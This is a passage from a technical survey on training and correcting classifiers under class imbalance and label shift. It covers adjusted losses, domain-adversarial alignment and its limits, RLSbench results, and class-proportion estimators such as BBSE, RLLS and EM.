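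Wang and colleagues trained neural networks on images of cats and dogs with a 10:1 imbalance and tested them on equal numbers of each. When training continued after the networks reached perfect training accuracy, weights helped more with the new loss than with log loss, and raising the weights to the power 3/2 helped further. Early stopping improved weighted training with both losses, but the new loss still did better on this dataset.

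#### Additive and multiplicative adjustments

Another approach changes the scores inside the loss. Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combined several such changes in the vector-scaling loss. If f_y(x) is the model's score for class y, the loss on an example of that class is

−ω_y log [ exp(Δ_y f_y(x) + ι_y) / Σ exp(Δ_c f_c(x) + ι_c) ],

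where the sum runs over all classes c, ω_y is an ordinary weight, Δ_y multiplies the score and ι_y is added to it.

Logit adjustment, which Menon and colleagues proposed, uses only the additive term. Setting ι_y = −log v(y) corrects for label shift. With enough data, training makes f_y(x) − log v(y) match the logarithm of the source posterior, apart from a constant shared by all classes. The developer omits ι_y at prediction time, so f_y(x) equals log p(y|x) + log v(y), which is the logarithm of the target posterior, again up to a constant. In the example with 1% positives and a balanced target, the adjustment also gives each positive 99 times the influence of a negative at the start of training, when all scores are zero.

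On separable data, however, an additive adjustment, like a weight, eventually stops affecting a linear model's boundary. When margins are large, adding a constant to the score multiplies the loss by a constant, as a weight would. Kini and colleagues proved that the weight ω and the additive adjustment ι do not affect the direction of the final linear classifier, but the multiplicative adjustment Δ does. Multiplying the scores makes the loss fall at a different rate for each class. In the two-point example, setting Δ to 0.5 for the positive and 1 for the negative moves the final boundary from 1 to 0.67, which gives the positive twice the negative's margin.

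Early in training, when the scores are near zero, a smaller multiplicative factor Δ for the rare class has the drawback of reducing that class's influence. The additive term can compensate. In Kini and colleagues' experiments on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, where class sizes fall gradually, a network with only the multiplicative adjustment reached about 93% training accuracy after 200 passes through the data. Including the additive term raised this to about 97%. After 300 passes, the two methods had similar accuracy on balanced test data, as the theory predicts.

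The table gives their accuracies on balanced test data. The largest class has 100 times as many training images as the smallest. In the "step" versions, half the classes are equally rare.

| Training loss | CIFAR-10, long tail | CIFAR-10, step | CIFAR-100, long tail | CIFAR-100, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 71.9% | 62.7% | 38.8% | 39.5% |
| Class-weighted log loss | 72.6% | 67.3% | 40.5% | 40.1% |
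| Additive adjustment | 80.8% | 78.2% | 42.9% | 45.7% |
| Multiplicative adjustment | 79.6% | 73.3% | 42.6% | 44.1% |
| Vector scaling (both) | 80.8% | 79.1% | 43.5% | 46.5% |

The additive adjustment did better than the multiplicative one on all four datasets, although only the multiplicative one affects the final boundary in the theorem. Training for a limited time may not reach that boundary. Kini and colleagues also chose the settings for the three adjusted losses on the same images they used to report accuracy, which favours these losses over the others. Vector scaling includes the other two adjustments as special cases, so tuning it this way should give accuracy at least equal to theirs.

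The multiplicative term helped more on Waterbirds, the bird dataset with misleading backgrounds, after 300 passes. Worst-group accuracy was 68.1% with log loss, 70.1% with the additive adjustment, 75.4% with the multiplicative one and 76.7% with both. For this test, Kini and colleagues set the adjustments by a fixed rule instead of tuning them.

Wang and colleagues compared their loss with these methods on the imbalanced cats and dogs data, training every network until it fitted the data perfectly. Their loss performed about as well as logit adjustment and 2% below vector scaling, with overlapping confidence intervals. Vector scaling had reached only 58.6% accuracy with settings from the published range. A wider search of settings raised this by 10%, and the best ones were close to those for logit adjustment.

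## Domain-aligned representations under changing class proportions

Weights and adjusted losses help little when the target inputs look unlike anything in the source, as when a model trained on photographs is applied to cartoons. Domain-adversarial training learns features in which source and target inputs look alike. Ganin and colleagues described the standard version, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), in 2016. But if the class proportions differ between source and target, matching the features can cause errors that an unadapted classifier would not make.

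### How the training works

A DANN has three parts. A feature extractor h turns each input into a vector z = h(x), a label classifier f predicts the class from z, and a domain classifier g predicts from z whether the input came from the source or the target. Training solves

min over h and f, max over g of L_label(f, h) − λ L_domain(g, h),

where L_label is the average loss on the labelled source data, L_domain is the domain classifier's loss on both sets of inputs, and λ sets the balance. The domain classifier learns to tell the two sets apart, while the extractor learns features that make this harder but still let f predict the source labels.

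If the extractor succeeds completely, no domain classifier can do better than chance. With equal numbers of source and target inputs, the best classifier's odds are then 1 everywhere, so the density ratio in feature space, q(z)/p(z), is also 1.

The usual justification for domain-aligned representations is an upper bound on the target error by Ben-David and colleagues. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) examines this bound, which is the sum of the source error, a distance between the two feature distributions, and the lowest combined error a single classifier could achieve on source and target. Domain-adversarial training reduces the first two terms, but the third also depends on the features and can rise as the others fall.

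Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has one numerical input. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0 and are positive above −1/2. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2 and are positive below 3/2. The rule "positive between −1/2 and 3/2" is right on both. Suppose the extractor adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from target inputs. The feature distributions then match perfectly, both uniform between 0 and 1, but the source positives fill the upper half of the interval and the target positives fill the lower half. Any classifier on these features that is right about a point in one domain is wrong about it in the other, so its source and target error rates always add up to 100%.

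Half the cases in each domain are positive here, so alignment can fail even when the class proportions stay the same. When the proportions change, alignment makes some error unavoidable.

### Aligned features force the same predicted proportions

Suppose the source and target feature distributions match exactly, and the label classifier is perfect on a source with 50% positives. Its predictions depend only on the features, so it labels half of the target positive, just as it does the source. If only 10% of the target is positive, at least 40% of its target predictions are wrong, compared with 10% for a model that always predicts "negative".

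Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, prove a general bound for two classes. If a model has zero source error and its representations are exactly aligned across domains, its target error is at least the difference between the source and target shares of positives. In their example, dogs fall from 50% of images to 25%, so such a model can be at most 75% accurate on the target.

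Pure label shift creates a different conflict. The distribution of z within each class is then the same in both domains, so with two classes

p(z) − q(z) = [p(1) − q(1)] × [p(z|1) − p(z|0)].

If the class proportions differ, the left side can be zero only when p(z|1) = p(z|0), so the features contain no information about the label. Under pure label shift, exact alignment therefore rules out a perfect source classifier. The 40% case also requires a change in appearance, such as from photographs to cartoons.

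In the two-Gaussian example, the best domain classifier predicts "source" whenever x is above zero and is right 63.7% of the time. The best source classifier uses the same boundary to predict "positive". To mislead the domain classifier, the extractor has to blur the distinction that the source classifier needs, and λ controls how much it does so. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) likewise concludes that, under label shift, feature distributions cannot match both overall and within each class.

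### A lower bound on the combined error

Real training achieves neither perfect alignment nor zero source error. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound that covers the imperfect case. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance d, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Its square is the average KL divergence, in bits, of the two distributions from their midpoint. If ε_p and ε_q are the source and target errors, and the class proportions are at least as far apart as the features, then

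ε_p + ε_q ≥ ½ [d(p(y), q(y)) − d(p(z), q(z))]².

The proof links the true source proportions to the true target proportions in three steps:

1. The true and predicted proportions in the source differ by at most √ε_p.
2. The predicted proportions in the source and target differ by no more than the features do, because the predictions are computed from the features.
3. The predicted and true proportions in the target differ by at most √ε_q.

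The distance between the true proportions is at most the sum of these three gaps, and rearranging gives the bound. Zhao and colleagues also show that the bound still holds with separate extractors for source and target.

For a change from 50% to 10% positives, the squared distance between the class proportions is about 0.147, so with perfect alignment the two errors must add up to at least 7.3%. This bound is weak, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always tight. For two classes, applying the same three steps directly to the share of positives shows that the errors add up to at least 40% under perfect alignment, even if the source classifier is imperfect.

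Zhao and colleagues also trained a DANN on pairs of handwritten and street-number digit datasets whose class proportions differ. In all four tests, target accuracy rose quickly, peaked within ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source training accuracy kept rising. The bound would predict this decline, but the datasets also differ in appearance, so the result does not isolate the cause.

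#### Relaxing the alignment

Wu and colleagues only require q(z)/p(z) to stay below 1 + β, rather than equal 1. Target features must then lie where source features are reasonably common, but source and target features may occur in different proportions. A perfect classifier becomes possible once 1 + β reaches the largest ratio of a class's target proportion to its source proportion, which is 1.8 in the two-Gaussian example. In their experiments, the relaxed requirement improved target accuracy when the class proportions changed and made little difference otherwise.

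The developer has to choose β without knowing the class ratios. If β is too small, the original problem returns. If it is too large, the guarantee weakens whenever the source classifier makes errors. Wu and colleagues also point out that many alignments can meet the condition, including ones that place target dogs among source cats. Guaranteeing that training finds the right alignment requires further assumptions about the data.

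### How feature reduction can destroy covariate shift

Class proportions can also change under covariate shift, so the counting argument applies there too. Learning features can also make the covariate shift assumption fail, because an extractor usually discards information. This happened when the clinic that moved district stopped recording age.

In Tasche's example, 30% of source cases are positive. The source inputs are normally distributed within each class, with mean 0 for negatives, mean 1.5 for positives, and variance 1 for both. The target inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 2.5 and the same overall variance as the source inputs. The posterior at each x is the same as in the source, so this is covariate shift. Averaging the posterior over the target inputs gives a true share of positives of about 76%.

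Now replace x with a yes-or-no feature that records only whether x exceeds 1.31, the point where the source posterior is one half.

| Value of the feature | Positive in the source | Positive in the target |
|---|---|---|
| x above 1.31 | 72% | 85% |
| x below 1.31 | 17% | 30% |

Both rates rise because target inputs lie further to the right within each group. A developer who applied the source rates to the target would estimate 63% positives instead of 76%. Tasche repeated the calculation for a range of thresholds, and the estimates did not match the true share.

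Tasche's theorem guarantees covariate shift only for sufficient features, meaning those that preserve the source posterior of the full input. The source posterior is a sufficient feature, and so is any strictly increasing function of it. A two-valued feature cannot be sufficient if the posterior varies continuously. An insufficient feature may still preserve covariate shift for a particular target, but a developer without target labels cannot count on that. Domain-adversarial training makes sufficiency harder to achieve because it trains the extractor to discard anything that separates source from target, including information that the posterior depends on.

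If two domains differ only in their class proportions, that remains true after the features are reduced to any representation. In Tasche's source domain, about 57% of positives and 9% of negatives exceed 1.31. If only the class proportions changed, both rates would stay the same. This is why a developer can estimate the new class proportions from a classifier's output alone.

### Generalised label shift

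Raw images rarely satisfy label shift when their style changes. A cartoon cat is not drawn from the same distribution as a photographed one. Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, therefore impose the assumption on the learned features instead of the inputs. A representation satisfies generalised label shift if

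p(z|y) = q(z|y) for every class y.

Class proportions and the appearance of each class may both change, provided the extractor removes the difference in appearance. A constant feature also meets this condition, so the features must be useful for classification too. If they are, the guarantee is fairly strong, because the source and target errors add up to at most twice the source error on the worst class.

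The developer cannot check the condition directly, because q(z|y) depends on target labels. But it implies that

q(z) = Σ v(y) p(y) p(z|y),

so the target features should match the source features after each source example is given its class ratio v(y) as a weight. Ordinary DANN matches them without the weights. In the two-Gaussian example, x itself satisfies the condition. With the right weights, the source and target distributions of x are already identical, and the domain classifier has nothing to detect. The extractor no longer gains by blurring the classes.

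#### The weighted losses

Tachet des Combes and colleagues' algorithm starts with every class ratio equal to 1. During each pass through the data, it trains the network with two weighted losses:

- In the adversarial loss, each source example counts v(y) times and each target example counts once.
- In the classification loss, each source example has a weight inversely proportional to its class's frequency, which makes all classes count equally.

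After each pass, the algorithm re-estimates the class ratios from the classifier's mistakes on source data and its predictions on target data, then averages the new estimate with the old one.

The paper's introduction says the class ratios weight both losses, but its formula for the classification loss uses balanced weights. The difference matters when classes overlap. In the two-Gaussian example, balanced weights would leave the threshold at zero, while class ratios would move it to the best value, 1.10.

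The estimator can also fail to correct wrong weights. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that if the source error is zero and the features match under some set of weights, the estimator returns those weights, whether or not they are correct. For example, if a network had already aligned its features with every ratio set to 1, the estimate would be 1 for every class. In their experiments, the weights moved towards the true values during training but did not quite reach them.

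#### Gains over ordinary alignment

Most of the standard datasets have fairly balanced classes. To create a larger shift, Tachet des Combes and colleagues kept only 30% of the source images from half the classes. The table gives target accuracy on these altered versions. Digits uses two collections of handwritten digits, VisDA goes from synthetic to real images, and the two Office datasets contain pictures of everyday objects from different settings.

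| Dataset | No adaptation | DANN | DANN with estimated class ratios | DANN with true class ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| VisDA | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Office-31 | 75.7% | 76.2% | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| Office-Home | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

On both Office datasets, the shift removed nearly all the benefit of ordinary DANN, and weighting restored it. On the unaltered datasets, weighting added only 1.2 to 2.7 points. Weighting also improved accuracy on all 100 digit tasks with randomly chosen class subsets, and the improvement tended to grow with the difference in class proportions.

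Almost all of this gain comes from weighting the adversarial loss. On the altered digits, with the true class ratios, weighting only the adversarial loss raised accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, while weighting only the classification loss raised it to 84.5%.

Conditional DANN (CDANN), whose domain classifier receives the features combined with the predicted class probabilities, improved less, by 5.0 points on the altered digits and 2.3 on the altered Office-31.

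These figures are the best test accuracy each network reached during training. Tachet des Combes and colleagues chose this measure to be fair to DANN, whose accuracy declines as training continues. A developer without target labels would not know when to stop training to get this accuracy.

### RLSbench

Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test under stricter rules in *RLSbench*. In their setting, which they call relaxed label shift, class proportions may change arbitrarily, but p(x|y) changes only to a limited extent and in ways that arise naturally. Of the benchmark's 14 datasets, 11 contain images, two contain tables and one contains text. The tasks include recognising objects, finding tumours, classifying satellite images and predicting hospital readmission.

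These datasets provide 56 pairs of source and target. Some pairs use held-out source data as the target, so they test pure label shift. For each pair, Garg and colleagues left the source unchanged and resampled the target twice at each of five levels of severity, producing 560 pairs. They drew the new class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of proportions that add up to 1. Its parameters were the original target proportions multiplied by a constant α, and smaller values of α produce larger shifts.

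With ten equally common classes, two random target examples have a 10% chance of belonging to the same class. After resampling, that chance averages 18% at α = 10 and 70% at α = 0.5, where one or two classes usually dominate. The mildest level keeps the original target proportions, which Garg and colleagues describe as close to the source's. VisDA is an exception, because cars' share of its real target images is more than twice their share of its synthetic source images.

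They tested 13 adaptation methods from three families:

- Alignment methods include DANN, CDANN and the weighted versions of both.
- Self-training methods, such as FixMatch, Noisy Student and SENTRY, train the model on its own predictions for target inputs.
- Test-time methods adjust a few parameters of a finished model. BN-adapt updates its batch-normalisation statistics on target data, and TENT makes its target predictions more confident.

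Garg and colleagues trained more than 30,000 models. They chose settings and stopping points using only source data, as a developer without target labels would have to.

#### Resampling and reweighting

Most of the methods improved on source-only training when the class proportions changed little. At α = 0.5, the most severe level, all the popular image methods except Noisy Student often did worse than source-only training. The problem therefore extends beyond adversarial alignment.

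Garg and colleagues then combined two existing corrections that work with almost any method:

1. Resample the source so that all classes are equally common.
2. Before each pass, predict the class of every target input and resample the target so that the predicted classes are equally common.
3. Run one pass of the adaptation method on the two resampled sets, then return to step 2.
4. After training, estimate the target's class proportions, multiply each predicted class probability by the estimated share of that class, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

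If the resampling worked perfectly, both sets would have the same class proportions and alignment would no longer force errors. The final reweighting would then adapt the balanced classifier to the real target.

The resampling relies on predicted labels, so it can't balance the classes exactly when they overlap. In the two-Gaussian target, the source classifier labels 22.7% of inputs positive, and only 37% of those are actual positives. Drawing half the sample from the predicted positives and half from the predicted negatives raises the share of actual positives from 10% to about 20%, far short of 50%.

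#### What improved

Under large shifts, the two steps together often added 2 to 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the class proportions didn't change, the steps changed accuracy by less than half a point. The table gives average accuracy on the 11 image datasets across all five levels of severity, so the gains look smaller there than under large shifts alone.

| Method | No correction | Reweighting only | Resampling only | Both |
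|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 68.9% | 69.0% | – | – |
| BN-adapt | 69.7% | 70.5% | 70.8% | 70.9% |
| TENT | 69.7% | 70.4% | 70.8% | 71.1% |
| DANN | 70.9% | 71.7% | 71.6% | 71.8% |
| CDANN | 71.4% | 72.0% | 72.1% | 72.3% |
| FixMatch | 73.4% | 74.1% | 73.7% | 74.1% |
| Noisy Student | 69.7% | 69.6% | 69.5% | 69.6% |

FixMatch was the most accurate image method with or without the corrections. But with both corrections, BN-adapt and TENT, which need much less computation, were often the best methods at the most severe level.

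On the text dataset, CivilComments, reweighting alone raised the source-only model's score from 86.8% to 89.1%, and no combination of adaptation method and corrections beat that by more than 0.2 points. On the tabular datasets, CDANN with both corrections was best overall, but it beat a reweighted source-only model by less than one point on each. So most of the benefit on text and tabular data came from correcting the class proportions.

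#### What did not improve

On FMoW, a collection of satellite images from different years, the two steps together lowered DANN from 60.1% to 54.5% and CDANN from 60.8% to 55.2%, although Garg and colleagues summarise the steps as helping on all the image datasets. Resampling caused the drop, since reweighting alone helped both methods slightly. Low accuracy does not fully explain the drop, because DANN was less accurate on DomainNet, at 51.9%, and the same steps raised it to 53.5%. No adaptation method on FMoW beat the source-only model, which scored 69.0% without correction and 70.3% with reweighting.

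Reweighting also hurt the source-only model by 1.3 to 2.3 points on DomainNet, Office-Home and VisDA. In all three, image style changes substantially, for example from photographs to sketches. The estimates of class proportions assume that p(x|y) stays the same, so they are least reliable on these datasets.

The methods designed for changing class proportions did poorly. Averaged over the image datasets, weighting changed DANN's score from 70.9% to 70.8% and CDANN's from 71.4% to 71.5%. SENTRY, which also resamples by predicted class, scored 66.1%, below the source-only model. Under severe shifts, weighted DANN, weighted CDANN and SENTRY often did worse than no adaptation.

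This contrasts sharply with the gains that Tachet des Combes and colleagues reported. They changed the source proportions instead of the target's and reported the best test accuracy during training, while the RLSbench averages include mild shifts. Garg and colleagues note that, with unlimited data, weighted alignment and their own procedure make the same correction. One possible reason the two methods differ with limited data is that loss weights tend to lose their effect in large networks, while resampling changes which examples the network sees.

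When training stops matters as much as many of these corrections. When Garg and colleagues used target labels to decide when to stop, accuracy changed by about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data, and on images the difference grew as the shift became more severe. A method that looks better when stopped this way may therefore offer no advantage to a developer who has only source labels.

*SKADA-Bench* (2024), a later benchmark that also selects models without target labels, found a similar weakness outside neural networks. The mapping methods it tested, which transform the data to bring source and target together, were nearly as accurate as models trained on target labels when p(x|y) changed. They performed poorly when the class proportions changed, while methods that reweight the source examples remained robust.

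## Estimating the new class proportions and correcting the classifier

Several of the corrections above need the class ratios v(y) = q(y)/p(y), but the developer has no target labels. Under label shift, unlabelled target inputs are enough to estimate these ratios. The classifier can make many mistakes, as long as its error rates within each class are the same in the source and the target. The developer first estimates q(y), then uses it to correct the classifier.

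### Black-box shift estimation

In the two-Gaussian example, the source classifier predicts "positive" whenever x is above zero. On held-out source data, it flags 84.1% of positives (the hit rate) and 15.9% of negatives (the false-positive rate). Label shift changes neither rate, so if a share π of the target is positive, the classifier flags a share

0.841 π + 0.159 (1 − π)

of the target inputs. The developer can count these without any labels and finds 22.7%. Solving for π gives (0.227 − 0.159)/(0.841 − 0.159), or 10%, which is the true share.

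Lipton and colleagues extended this calculation to any number of classes and called it black-box shift estimation (BBSE), because it uses only the classifier's outputs. They trace the idea to a 1966 paper by Buck and Gart on screening tests in epidemiology. Write ŷ for the predicted class and C for the confusion matrix, whose entry C(i, j) is the share of source examples with predicted class i and true class j. Under label shift,

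q(ŷ = i) = Σ C(i, j) v(j),

where the sum runs over the true classes j. This gives one equation per class, and the class ratios are the unknowns. In the two-Gaussian example, the equations are

0.421 v(0) + 0.079 v(1) = 0.773
0.079 v(0) + 0.421 v(1) = 0.227,

and the solution is v(0) = 1.8 and v(1) = 0.2.

The confusion matrix has to come from source examples that the classifier did not train on. A network that fits its training set perfectly has a hit rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of zero on that set. With those rates, the estimate would be 22.7%, the same as the raw count.

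#### Conditions

BBSE assumes label shift and requires every target class to occur in the source. If patients with a new disease arrive at a clinic, BBSE's equations have no term for that disease, so the method counts those patients under the existing classes.

The matrix C must also be invertible, meaning that no class's column is a combination of the others. A classifier can be inaccurate and badly calibrated and still meet this condition. The condition fails if the classifier never predicts some rare class, because that class's row of C is then all zeros. Lipton and colleagues suggest replacing predicted labels with predicted probabilities, which can reveal a class that is never the most probable one. The developer can also merge the classes that the classifier confuses, or use a pseudo-inverse, which picks one of the many solutions.

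#### Nearly singular matrices

A confusion matrix can be invertible and still give useless estimates. With two classes, BBSE divides by the hit rate minus the false-positive rate, so a small difference magnifies any error in the count. With 1,000 target inputs and an exactly known confusion matrix, the standard error of the estimated share is about 1.9 percentage points in the two-Gaussian example. With a weak classifier that flags 55% of positives and 45% of negatives, it is about 16 points, which is larger than the share being estimated.

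For more classes, the smallest singular value of C, σ_min, plays the role of that difference. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with n source examples, m target inputs and k classes, the squared error of the estimated ratios is at most a constant times

(1/σ_min²) × [ ‖v‖² (log n)/n + k (log m)/m ],

where ‖v‖² is the sum of the squared class ratios. The bound applies only once n exceeds 80 (log n)/σ_min².

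Class imbalance in the source makes this worse. The entries in a class's column add up to its share of the source, so σ_min cannot exceed the share of the rarest class. Even a perfect classifier has σ_min = 0.01 if the rarest class makes up 1% of the source. Lipton and colleagues therefore advise collecting equal numbers of examples from each class when developers can choose which examples to label and know nothing about the target.

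Sampling error can also make an estimated ratio negative, usually for a class that is rare in the target. A negative weight would lower the training loss when the classifier gets that class wrong, so Lipton and colleagues replace negative ratios with zero. If σ_min falls below a chosen limit, they set every ratio to 1, which leaves the classifier uncorrected. Since σ_min depends only on source data, a developer can also use it to choose between candidate classifiers.

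### Regularised learning under label shift

Replacing all the ratios with 1 is an abrupt remedy. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues proposed a more gradual one, regularised learning under label shift (RLLS). They estimate the departure from no shift, θ = v − 1, by choosing the θ that minimises

‖Cθ − b‖ + Δ‖θ‖,

where b is the difference between the predicted class shares in the target and in the source. The first term asks θ to explain that difference. The second penalises large shifts, and Δ should reflect how uncertain the estimate of C is.

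Because neither length in this formula is squared, the minimiser is exactly the BBSE solution when Δ is smaller than σ_min. In the two-Gaussian example, σ_min is 0.34, so any smaller Δ still returns 10% positives, while any larger one returns 50%, meaning no shift. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues avoided the squared penalty because it could shrink the estimate too much when the true shift is large. In their experiments, a hundredth of the theoretical Δ worked better, and they recommend tuning Δ.

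A second step scales the result. The final weights are 1 + λθ, with λ between 0 and 1. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound on the classifier's excess target error contains

(1 − λ)‖θ‖ + λ × (error of the estimated θ).

The first part is the error from correcting too little, and the second is the error from relying on a noisy estimate. The expression is linear in λ, so its minimum is always at 0 or 1. Under this theory, it is therefore best to make no correction until the developer has enough target inputs, and then to correct fully.

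Intermediate values helped in practice. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, with five of the ten classes at 1% each, and tested on a balanced target. Unweighted training did best with very few target inputs, partial weights with between 10 and 500, and full weights with more than 1,000.

### Expectation maximisation

BBSE treats an input just above the decision boundary the same as one far beyond it. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm that Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published in 2002 uses the full posterior instead:

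1. Start with the source proportions as the estimate, q̂(y) = p(y).
2. Multiply each target input's source posterior p(y|x) by q̂(y)/p(y), and rescale the results to add up to 1.
3. Average these adjusted posteriors over all target inputs. The averages are the new q̂(y).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) stop iterating when no class's share changes by more than a millionth between rounds, or after 100 rounds.

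In the first round of the two-Gaussian example, every ratio is 1, so step 2 changes nothing. Step 3 averages σ(2x) over the target and gives 28% positives, the same biased estimate that "probabilistic classify and count" returns. In the second round, the ratios are 0.28/0.5 for positives and 0.72/0.5 for negatives. At x = 1.10, they reduce the source odds from about 9 to 3.5, a probability of 78%. Averaging the adjusted posteriors over the target gives a new estimate of 18.6% positives.

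| Round | Share assumed | Probability of "positive" at x = 1.10 | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 28.0% |
| 2 | 28.0% | 78% | 18.6% |
| 3 | 18.6% | 67% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 60% | 12.4% |
| Limit | 10% | 50% | 10% |

By the tenth round, the estimate is within about 0.1 points of the truth.

The reason it converges there is that EM finds the class ratios that make the observed target inputs most probable. Under label shift, the target density at x is p(x) Σ v(y) p(y|x). The factor p(x) doesn't depend on the ratios, so the most likely ratios are those that maximise the average of

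log Σ v(y) p(y|x)

over the target inputs. This function is concave, so it has no false peaks, and other optimisation methods reach the same maximum.

#### Why the posteriors must be calibrated

The likelihood argument requires the true source posterior, but a developer has only a classifier's estimate of it. Suppose a classifier reports only which side of zero x is on, always with the same confidence, and is right 84.1% of the time in the source. If its reported confidence is also 84.1%, EM returns the correct 10% positives. If it reports 95%, EM returns 19.7%, because that confidence implies few false alarms and EM therefore counts most of the flagged inputs as positives. If it reports 80%, EM returns 4.5%. More target data would not correct either error. BBSE returns 10% in every case because it uses the classifier's measured error rates instead of its reported confidence.

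In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) analysed an example of this kind and found that the error is proportional to both the size of the shift and the miscalibration. They proved that EM converges to the true ratios if the classifier is canonically calibrated and its confusion matrix, computed from predicted probabilities, is invertible. Canonical calibration is stricter than calibrating each class's probability separately, because it requires that among source inputs given the same full set of class probabilities, the classes occur in exactly those proportions.

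A classifier can be calibrated and still predict poorly. For example, one that predicts 50% for every input in the balanced source is perfectly calibrated but fails the second condition.

#### Bias-corrected temperature scaling

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar found that EM did worse than BBSE with an ordinary network's probabilities, which are usually too confident. It did clearly better once they calibrated the network with a method they named bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS). This adds a constant for each class to ordinary temperature scaling, so that the probability of class y becomes proportional to

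exp(s_y/T + b_y),

where s_y is the network's score and T is the temperature, the same for every class. The developer fits T and the constants b_y by log loss on held-out source data.

The constants make the average predicted probability of each class equal to its frequency in that held-out data. Without them, a network might assign "cat" an average probability of 15% when 10% of the source images are cats. EM would then estimate that cats are more common in the target data than in the source data, even if the class proportions had not changed.

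### How the two approaches relate

Garg and colleagues show that BBSE and EM both replace each input x with a summary z and match the distribution of z across the two domains. Label shift keeps p(z|y) the same for any such summary, so the true class ratios satisfy

Σ p(z, y) v(y) = q(z) for every value of z.

BBSE uses the predicted class as z and solves the equations directly, while EM uses the full set of predicted probabilities as z and finds the best fit by maximum likelihood.

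Garg and colleagues ran maximum likelihood on the coarse summary to find out which difference matters. They gave every input with the same predicted class the same probabilities, from the confusion matrix. This version performed about as well as BBSE, so the advantage of EM comes from the detail in the probabilities.

In the two-Gaussian example, with 1,000 target inputs and exact knowledge of the source, maximum likelihood on the full posterior has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for BBSE. BBSE would need about 1.7 times as many target inputs to match that precision.

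Garg and colleagues ran their experiments on the same pair of Gaussians, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on CIFAR-10. EM had the lowest mean squared error for every size of shift and sample they tried. Its error was 2 to 10 times lower than that of the confusion-matrix methods, depending on the size of the shift. They used the exact posterior for the Gaussians and BCTS for the images, so these results show how EM performs with good calibration.

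The error bound for EM has one part that shrinks as the target sample grows and another proportional to the calibration error. Only more labelled source data or a better calibration method can reduce the second part. The developer also has to calibrate finer summaries with a limited number of source examples, and may overfit.

### Using the estimate

After estimating the class ratios, a developer can either retrain the classifier with each source example weighted by v(y), or keep the classifier and adjust its posteriors as in step 2 of EM. If the developer ran EM, the posteriors are already adjusted. In the two-Gaussian example, either method moves the threshold from 0 to 1.10 and cuts the error from 15.9% to 7.0%. Doing both is a mistake because the retrained model already outputs target posteriors, and adjusting them again would move the threshold to 2.20.

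Adjustment is usually better for large neural networks, because class weights tend to lose their effect on them. It also takes almost no computation, so a developer can serve several targets with one model or update the correction every week.

Retraining has an advantage over adjusting the posteriors when the model is misspecified or badly calibrated. For example, the model σ(4x + b) is overconfident because its slope should be 2. Unweighted training gives b = 0, and adjusting the posteriors with the correct ratios moves the threshold only to 0.55, for an error of 8.7%. Retraining with class weights moves it to 0.82, for an error of about 7.4%. But temperature scaling with T = 2 would correct the slope, and adjustment would then give an error of 7.0%. Retraining is more useful when no simple rescaling can fix the scores, as with a small model that can fit only some regions of the input well.

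#### How accurate the estimate has to be

The table shows the effect of adjusting the source posterior with a wrong estimate of the share of positives. The true share is 10%.

| Estimated share of positives | Threshold | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no correction) | 0 | 15.9% |
| 28% | 0.47 | 9.3% |
| 20% | 0.69 | 7.9% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 7.0% |
| 5% | 1.47 | 7.4% |
| 1% | 2.30 | 9.1% |

An estimate wrong by a factor of two in either direction adds less than one percentage point to the error. Inputs near the threshold are hard to classify anyway, so moving the threshold a little changes few outcomes. A more accurate estimator can therefore leave classification accuracy almost unchanged. The adjusted probabilities are more sensitive to the estimate. At x = 1.10, the adjusted probability is 69% with an estimate of 20% and 32% with an estimate of 5%.

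### The original experiments

Lipton and colleagues compared BBSE on MNIST with a version of kernel mean matching adapted to label shift. The kernel method has to invert a matrix with one row per example, and it could not handle more than about 8,000 examples. BBSE's error also fell faster as the dataset grew. BBSE did worse on very small datasets because it needs half the labelled data to train the classifier and half to estimate the confusion matrix. On CIFAR-10, they could compare BBSE only with unweighted training, and BBSE improved accuracy.

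Azizzadenesheli and colleagues reported that RLLS beat BBSE on both datasets, with the largest gains when the shift was large or the sample was small. With large shifts and many target inputs, RLLS's squared error was about a tenth of the baselines'. They also warned that unweighted training sometimes beat both methods, and that their experiments did not settle how weighting affects real data, which usually violate the label-shift assumption.

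Their results also show why accuracy can mislead after a severe target shift. When one class makes up nearly the whole target, a classifier that always predicts that class has high accuracy. They therefore also reported an F1 score averaged over the classes. Under the largest shift, BBSE and unweighted training had high accuracy but low F1 scores.

### Incremental prior updates

Recent work has tried to reduce EM's dependence on calibration. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, propose a method called LEIP, which counts labels instead of averaging probabilities:

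1. Find the classifier's lowest hit rate for any class on held-out source data. If it is 80%, keep the 80% of target inputs with the most confident predictions and count their predicted classes.
2. Take the remaining inputs in order of decreasing confidence. Adjust each one's posterior with the current class proportions, add its most likely class to the count and update the proportions.
3. Adjust every target input with the final proportions and count the most likely classes again. These counts are the estimate.

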